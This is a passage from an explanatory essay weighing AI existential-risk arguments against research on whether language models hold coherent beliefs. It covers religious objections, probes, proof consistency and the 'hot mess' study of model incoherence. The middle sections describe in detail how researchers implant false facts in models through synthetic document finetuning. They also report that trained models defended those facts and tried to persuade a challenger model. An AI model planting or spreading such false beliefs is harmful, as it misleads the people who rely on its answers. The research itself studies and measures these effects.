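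*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people saw news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. This counts against Cegłowski's fear that talk of superintelligence distracts people from what companies already do with AI, at least among the public, though he was mainly worried about programmers and investors. The results also show that headlines can change how worried people say they are without giving any premises. The experiments did not test whether the worry lasts or affects what anyone does.

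Yudkowsky and Soares presented the full argument to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The book became a bestseller, and some reviewers found it convincing. Others responded much as Alexander responds to Velikovsky. In *New Scientist*, Jacob Aron called the arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed. The philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks the danger is serious, rejected particular steps. He said the book relies too heavily on an analogy with human evolution and on a sudden jump in capability that would leave no time to learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer or concede his objection more easily than a general distrust of clever arguments, because it identifies what they would have to show.

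MIRI had asked Cegłowski for exactly this kind of disagreement. Its reply ends with five claims, and says that giving up any one of them would make MIRI much more sympathetic to his view:

- A machine can grow in power without growing in benevolence.
- Other things being equal, more computing ability brings more power.
- Machines can use it to improve themselves, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.
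- Companies have strong economic reasons to build independent agents that pursue the goals they are given.
- A general problem-solver without empathy is easier to build than one with it.

A sceptic can use this list to choose which claim to dispute. The evidence from 2026 bears most directly on the claim about doubling times, and so far capabilities have not grown at that rate.

### Religious objections

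Some people reject the argument because of what they believe about God or the soul. Cegłowski allows that a very religious person might think a brain cannot exist without a soul, and so deny that the mind arises from ordinary matter. Religious organisations that have written about AI mostly take a subtler position.

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, comes closest to denying that premise. It teaches that human intelligence belongs to a person with a body and a spiritual soul, who seeks the truth and lives in relationship with others. The Vatican regards AI, which performs tasks, as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. A Catholic who accepts this will deny that engineers could reproduce a human mind by copying the brain's structure.

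The argument for danger doesn't depend on that premise. Carlsmith's systems need only outperform people at certain tasks, make plans and model the world accurately, and a machine might do all of this without a soul or any understanding in the Vatican's sense. *Antiqua et Nova* doesn't claim otherwise. Its discussion of autonomous weapons mentions researchers who fear that such technology could threaten the survival of humanity, and says that the danger deserves serious attention. It also warns against putting a human artefact in the place of God, which it calls idolatry. Cegłowski makes a similar charge when he calls belief in superintelligence a religion, but he means that it is foolish rather than sinful.

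The public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in 2019. Its signatories expect AI to far surpass many human abilities, so they accept the premises about what machines can do. But they say they do not fear the future, because nothing people create can thwart God's plan or replace humanity as the bearers of his image. They therefore reject Carlsmith's fifth premise, that AI could permanently disempower humanity. They do so because of a belief about God rather than about computers, much as Kurt Wise rejected evolution because he was sure of scripture.

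If they are right about God, the argument fails at that step, however good the evidence for the other steps. But their belief rules out only a final defeat of humanity. Christians who trust in providence have lived through plagues and wars, and generally think they should try to prevent them. Carlsmith's fourth premise, that machines that seek power will do more than a trillion dollars of damage, is compatible with everything in the statement.

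## Language models and the consequences of what they have been taught

Researchers can give a language model something close to a new belief and see what it infers from it, which nobody could do overnight with Kurt Wise. They choose a false statement, train a copy of the model on text that treats it as true, and compare the copy's answers with the original's. The copy's answers to other questions that depend on the statement should change if it treats the statement as true, but not if it has only learned to repeat it.

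Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught language models 24 false statements of varying plausibility. In one example, a model learns that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

### Implanting a false fact

Slocum and colleagues call their method *synthetic document finetuning*. They first write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the statement is true, including background, supporting reasons and some implications. A language model then proposes kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, and writes and revises them. The researchers train the target model on 40,000 of these documents, each with a marker at the start, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the markers and web pages, the model tends to bring up the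 false fact when asked about something else.

They compared it with two simpler methods. One puts a persuasive statement of the false fact in the model's instructions, without changing the model itself. The other, AlphaEdit, directly changes the internal weights that link a subject to a fact. The model was usually Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in late 2024 and which is now far behind the best models.

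The false facts fell into four groups. The last column describes what happened with synthetic documents.

| Kind of fact | Example | How well it took hold |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Firmly, and internally indistinguishable from a true fact |
| Earlier event, false but conceivable | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Firmly, and usually indistinguishable |
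| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly firmly, but internally distinguishable |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square | Unreliably, and it often gave way under challenge |

### Using the fact and defending it

Three tests measured whether the model used the fact when nobody mentioned it. In the first, the model did a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven. In the second, it answered questions about direct consequences, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs. In the third, it made rough estimates of things several steps removed from the fact. A bakery's maintenance budget, for instance, depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

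Models trained on synthetic documents usually gave answers consistent with the false fact, as did models given it only in their instructions. AlphaEdit did badly, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest, as if someone believed that cakes bake at 450°F but still set the oven to 350°F.

This is fairly good evidence that a model can carry a new premise into its other answers. But the documents state some of the fact's implications, so the model may have read certain consequences instead of working them out. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents helped the fact spread a great deal, which fits either explanation. Reading alone is a harder explanation to accept for more remote consequences, as when a model that had learned the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

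The researchers then tested whether models would keep the false fact when challenged. They told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked them to find the error in a passage that assumed the fact. They also had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, argue against the fact for four turns and point out contradictions. Models that had only read the fact in their instructions often abandoned it, while models trained on the documents mostly kept it. The trained models sometimes tried to persuade Claude, citing details from the invented world.

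Longer reasoning made almost no difference to whether the model stuck to false facts it had been taught. The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and asked it to think critically in up to 30 steps, or as if it had a whole working day. In one transcript, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F but still ended at 450°F. The model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning, whether true or false.

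Training on obvious falsehoods produced odder results. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a passage that stated the law, it could identify the law as wrong. Its answer depended on the kind of question, just as Devon's belief about human origins depended on whether the setting was religious.

### Looking inside the model

A model might act as if a statement were true while representing it internally as false. Slocum and colleagues checked for this with *linear probes*. A model computes thousands of numbers as it processes a statement, and a probe is a weighted sum of these numbers that separates one class of statements from another. The researchers trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted facts. Whether a false fact had been implanted with synthetic documents or with instructions,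 the probe usually classed it as true and the real fact as false, except for the most obvious falsehoods.

In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to tell the false ones from the true. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed all the false events dated after the training data ends and three of the five dated earlier.

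A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the fact. The researchers found that one of these probes responded to some features associated with hypothetical situations and others associated with how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have partly detected their style.

### What it would mean for a model to believe something

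Slocum and colleagues judge how deeply a model believes a fact by how widely the model uses it, how well the belief survives scrutiny, and how closely the fact's internal representation resembles that of genuine knowledge. The first criterion is close to Van Leeuwen's claim that factual beliefs guide action in every practical setting. The second nearly reverses another of his conditions, that factual beliefs give way to contrary evidence. A model that defends 450°F against correct arguments scores well on robustness, but a cook who did the same would seem dogmatic. The test measures how entrenched a belief is, in the sense used in theories of belief revision, not whether the model is right to keep it.

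Other philosophers would attribute beliefs to a model without examining its internals. On an *interpretationist* view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) applies this idea in an experiment, testing whether we can predict many different answers about the same case from a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief.

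Researchers gave a model 500 cases in each of three areas. They asked it whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, the model gave 16 answers in separate conversations: one numerical probability, two ratings on a five-point scale and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

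Call the inferred degree of belief *z*. For the decisions, Smolin and Wilder assume that the chance of a "yes" rises with *z* according to a simple rule, which one can write as

logit(chance of yes) = β × (logit(*z*) − logit(τ))

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x* ÷ (1 − *x*), τ is the degree of belief at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and β measures how sharply the answers change there. Suppose *z* is 0.3 and τ is 0.2. With β = 1, the model says "yes" 63 per cent of the time. With β = 5, it does so 94 per cent of the time, which is close to always acting when the belief exceeds the threshold.

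The researchers inferred *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. They tested nine models: Gemma 3 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The weaker models were much less predictable. GPT-5.6 Terra belongs to a recent generation, though OpenAI has since released a stronger one.

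The stronger models were also less sensitive to wording. Smolin and Wilder presented the same choice as a probability threshold, as a bet, and as a trade-off between two kinds of error. If missing a case of disease is four times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, the model should order the test whenever the chance of disease exceeds 20 per cent. The same threshold applies to a bet that wins four points or loses one. Weaker models often required a higher probability before betting. These wording effects had largely disappeared in the strongest model. For the best models, the probability they gave when asked directly had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

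These results make it reasonable to speak of a capable model's degree of belief about a yes-or-no question, but they don't show that the belief is accurate. A model that assigned the highest probability of illness to healthy patients, and recommended medical tests accordingly, could still get a perfect score. The results also don't test whether the model draws conclusions from several beliefs at once.

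### Proofs that contradict the prover

Formal proofs directly test whether a model can work out what follows from given statements, because every step has to follow from earlier ones. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked models to prove 300 results in the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The letters in the formulas had no particular meaning, and a program checked each step.

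The mistakes were often elementary. In one proof, GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15". In another, Gemini 3.1 inferred A4 from "if A4 then A10" and A10. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which most people commit in the card experiments. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one bad step from each proof that had any and separately asked the model that wrote it whether the conclusion followed. All nine models rejected all of these steps. They also gave correct counterexamples, so they were not simply answering "no" to everything.

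The models used "or" correctly in the exercise but got it wrong in the proof, whereas a student who doesn't understand "or" will make the same mistake in both.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe this as a failure to meet "epistemic obligations", which resemble Levi's commitments: a model that writes a proof is obliged not to reject its steps. To measure how well models meet these obligations, they define an *epistemic stability index*. If *r* is the share of a model's proofs that conflict with its separate judgements, then

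index = 1 − log(1 + 5*r*) ÷ log 6

The index is 1 when no proofs conflict and 0 when all of them do. Because of the logarithm, the first few conflicts lower it more than later ones do.

| Model | Proofs with a mistake the model itself rejects | Share of the 300 proofs | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
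| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |

GPT-5.2 has a 19 per cent chance (58 in 300) of contradicting itself, which is high for mistakes that the model rates as trivial. Arkoudas and Batzoglou put the chance at nearly 40 per cent because they read the index as the probability that a proof agrees with the model's own judgements. The index uses a logarithm, so it is not that probability.

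Each newer version of GPT and Gemini in the table contradicts itself less than the one before, but this seems to be mainly because newer models make fewer mistakes. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou count only failed proofs, the index for Gemini 3.1 is 0.14, which means that in almost three-quarters of those proofs the model had made a mistake it could recognise. Companies have since released stronger models than those in the table.

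The problem of the author's preface also applies to long proofs. By a conservative count, GPT-5.2 makes a logical error in about 0.9 per cent of the lines it writes, and GPT-5 in about 4 per cent. If errors were independent, GPT-5.2 would write a 100-line proof without a logical error about 40 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 less than 2 per cent. A model can therefore be very reliable about single steps and still be unreliable about remote consequences. Unlike most authors, though, it can find many of its errors by checking each line separately.

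### Probabilities that do not add up

The same kind of conflict appears in degrees of belief. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested whether a model's probabilities for related questions obey the laws of probability. Each of their 160 items had exactly one correct label out of three, for example that a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. They asked separately whether each label was right and whether it was *not* right. The two probabilities should add up to 1.

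The researchers tested Jev, a commercial system from the company TypeSafe that answers with probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run on two graphics cards. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's were off by 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities down, and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from the likelihood that its next word would be "yes" or "no". By that second method, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. A program that acted on these numbers could reach opposite decisions depending on whether the question contained "not".

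Jev made a different mistake. It gave single labels an average probability of 0.38, so its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14. People also tend to give a total above 1 when they judge three or more possibilities one at a time.

Neither system is a frontier model. Li and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-5 almost perfectly satisfied the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one. But satisfying this rule requires no knowledge, because a system that gave every label a probability of one third and every negation two thirds would never break it.

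Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, encountered this problem when he trained small models to be coherent. Following de Finetti, a second program searched for bets that would exploit contradictions in the model's credences, and training penalised the model for losing them. Violations of the rule for negation fell about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the model ended up giving uninformative answers. Adding a reward for accuracy fixed this. The largest model he measured, with 7 billion parameters, was almost perfectly coherent and also almost totally confident on most items, which he regards as partly a defect.

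He also gives a reason to expect inconsistency from any system that only learns to predict text. Suppose half the writers in its training data assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it write 80 per cent of the formal texts and 20 per cent of the casual ones. A perfect predictor will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after a casual one. Both predictions about what a writer would say are correct, but the truth of the claim doesn't depend on how formal the question is. More data of the same kind wouldn't close the gap. Companies also train their models in other ways, so the argument doesn't show that finished products must be inconsistent in this way.

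### The same question in a different setting

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) measured how much irrelevant context changes a model's answers. For example, they might add a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle to the start of an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers with the added context and 30 without it, and scored the model by how similar the two sets were.

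A consistency score can help identify which answers to trust, even though it uses no information about which are correct. On a set of arithmetic problems, a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one about 92 per cent of the time, averaged over 16 models. Asking the models how confident they were did hardly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Consistency also rose with release date across 26 models, but Wu and colleagues show this trend on only one set of questions, about high-school statistics. Consistency was a poor guide to correctness on those questions, since a correct answer had a higher consistency score than a wrong one only about 60 per cent of the time. Newer models may have become more consistent there partly by settling on the same wrong answers.

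A model can also give the right judgement without deriving it from anything else it accepts. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested this with G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. They gave such sentences to eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and to Claude Haiku 5.5, whose weights are not public.

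The models generally rated the sentences as worse than ordinary ones and better than contradictions, as people do. They also recognised that a pupil who reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet can add that she doesn't believe it. The researchers then asked each model what it would say in the place of speakers with different evidence and beliefs, and, separately, which of those speakers might have said Moore's sentence. The answers were inconsistent, because the models attributed the sentence to speakers in whose place they would have said something else. They did this more often when they reasoned before answering. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their recorded reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models apply a rule they remember about the paradox.

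### Belief bias and deductive closure

People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, and early language models showed a similar bias. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022), Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind gave models syllogisms with believable, unbelievable and meaningless content. The models reasoned more accurately when the logically correct answer agreed with what people believe. This is unsurprising because the models learned from human writing, where true conclusions are much more common than valid arguments for false ones.

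Newer models reason before they answer, which should help if belief bias comes from a quick first impression. In the proof experiment, the nine models made no errors on the single steps they were asked to re-examine. But those steps were about letters, and belief bias appears when a conclusion is about real things, such as cigarettes or police dogs. In the experiment with implanted facts, Qwen3-32B could reconsider the baking temperature as it reasoned, but it usually returned to its original answer. This is a failure to question a premise, which is different from misjudging whether a conclusion follows, so a reasoning model might have overcome belief bias in the strict sense and still be hard to argue out of a false belief.

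Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues had earlier tried to train models to affirm what follows from their own statements, using a method they called *deductive closure training* (2024). A model generates statements that its existing claims imply or contradict, and estimates how likely each is to be true. The method then picks the most probable set of mutually consistent statements and trains the model on it. For example, if a model affirms that all birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins don't fly, the method would keep the two claims the model rates most likely and train it to reject the third.

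This is a practical form of belief revision that uses probability as the measure of entrenchment. It has the same limitation, since a model that is most confident that all birds fly will become consistent by learning something false about penguins. Despite the name, the model's beliefs don't become deductively closed, because training can add only a limited number of consequences.

### Longer reasoning and the "hot mess"

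The tests described so far mostly suggest that more capable models are more consistent. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had proposed the opposite. He pointed out that people who fear a machine that turns the Earth into paper-clip factories assume it will be both superintelligent and "supercoherent". He wrote that humans are the cleverest animals and are "a hot mess" of inconsistent and self-defeating behaviour.

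He later tested the idea with colleagues. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong option, and gets closer to 1 the more a model's wrong answers vary between attempts.

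The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. These were 2025 models, well behind today's best. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which might explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less systematic.

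Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest ones, although that last trend was noisy. When the researchers allowed models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may therefore be partly a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong, rather than the cause.

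Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, needs careful interpretation because a model can make fewer errors and still score higher, as Hägele and colleagues say clearly. A model that passes a programming test nine times in ten has an error of 0.10, of which 0.01 is bias and 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. A model that passes once in ten has an error of 0.90, of which 0.81 is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0.1. The more dependable model looks far more "incoherent" because its few failures are exceptions to its usual behaviour.

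This supports the complaint in a blog post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that the researchers switch between their technical definition and the ordinary meaning of the word. Several of the researchers work at or with Anthropic. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the conclusion. A commenter on the first post was more sympathetic to the underlying idea, suggesting that Google is more capable but less well coordinated now than when it had fewer than ten employees.

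These findings can be reconciled, because a model can act consistently on what it has just concluded and still reach a different conclusion the next time. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The models' decisions also agreed better with probabilities from the same reasoning than with probabilities from another attempt. For a single decision this inconsistency may hardly matter, because one can run the model many times and average the answers. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging reduces the variance as theory predicts. But actions such as sending an email or deleting a file can't be averaged in this way.

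### From these models to more advanced ones

Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected capable AI to become coherent because incoherence puts a system at a disadvantage. The evidence on short, well-defined questions fits that expectation. Stronger models respond less to irrelevant wording and make decisions that better match their stated probabilities, and newer models write fewer proofs that they would themselves reject. But the trend covers only a few years, and companies train these systems to give correct answers, which are consistent with one another. The trend may therefore owe more to accuracy than to a separate tendency towards coherence. Questions the models get wrong could help distinguish the two explanations, and there was little sign in the proof experiment that errors were becoming consistent.

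Implanted facts give another reason for caution. Slocum and colleagues found some evidence that implanting false facts works better on larger models and still works on models that know about the method. If advanced models checked new beliefs against everything else they know, false ones should become harder to implant as models improve. The researchers don't claim that their finding will hold for much more capable systems, but at present larger models seem better at drawing conclusions from a false premise and no better at noticing that it is false.

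None of these experiments measured a model's goals. A consistent superintelligence is frightening only if it consistently pursues something harmful, and coherent probabilities and valid proofs don't show what a system's goals are. Hägele and colleagues think their results make it less likely that an advanced AI will consistently pursue a wrong goal, and more likely that it will cause something like an industrial accident. If they are right, Carlsmith's argument is somewhat weaker, because it depends on systems that make plans to gain power and carry them out. But even unsystematic failures can be disastrous when a machine controls something dangerous.

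Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their optimism about goals depends on models being trained toward roughly the intended objective. This held in their experiments because the tasks had right answers. When developers reward the wrong thing, part of the bias comes from the objective rather than from the model's failure to learn it. Better training would reduce the variance but not that part of the bias. Hägele and colleagues worry that the mistaken objective would then account for a growing share of the error as models became more capable.
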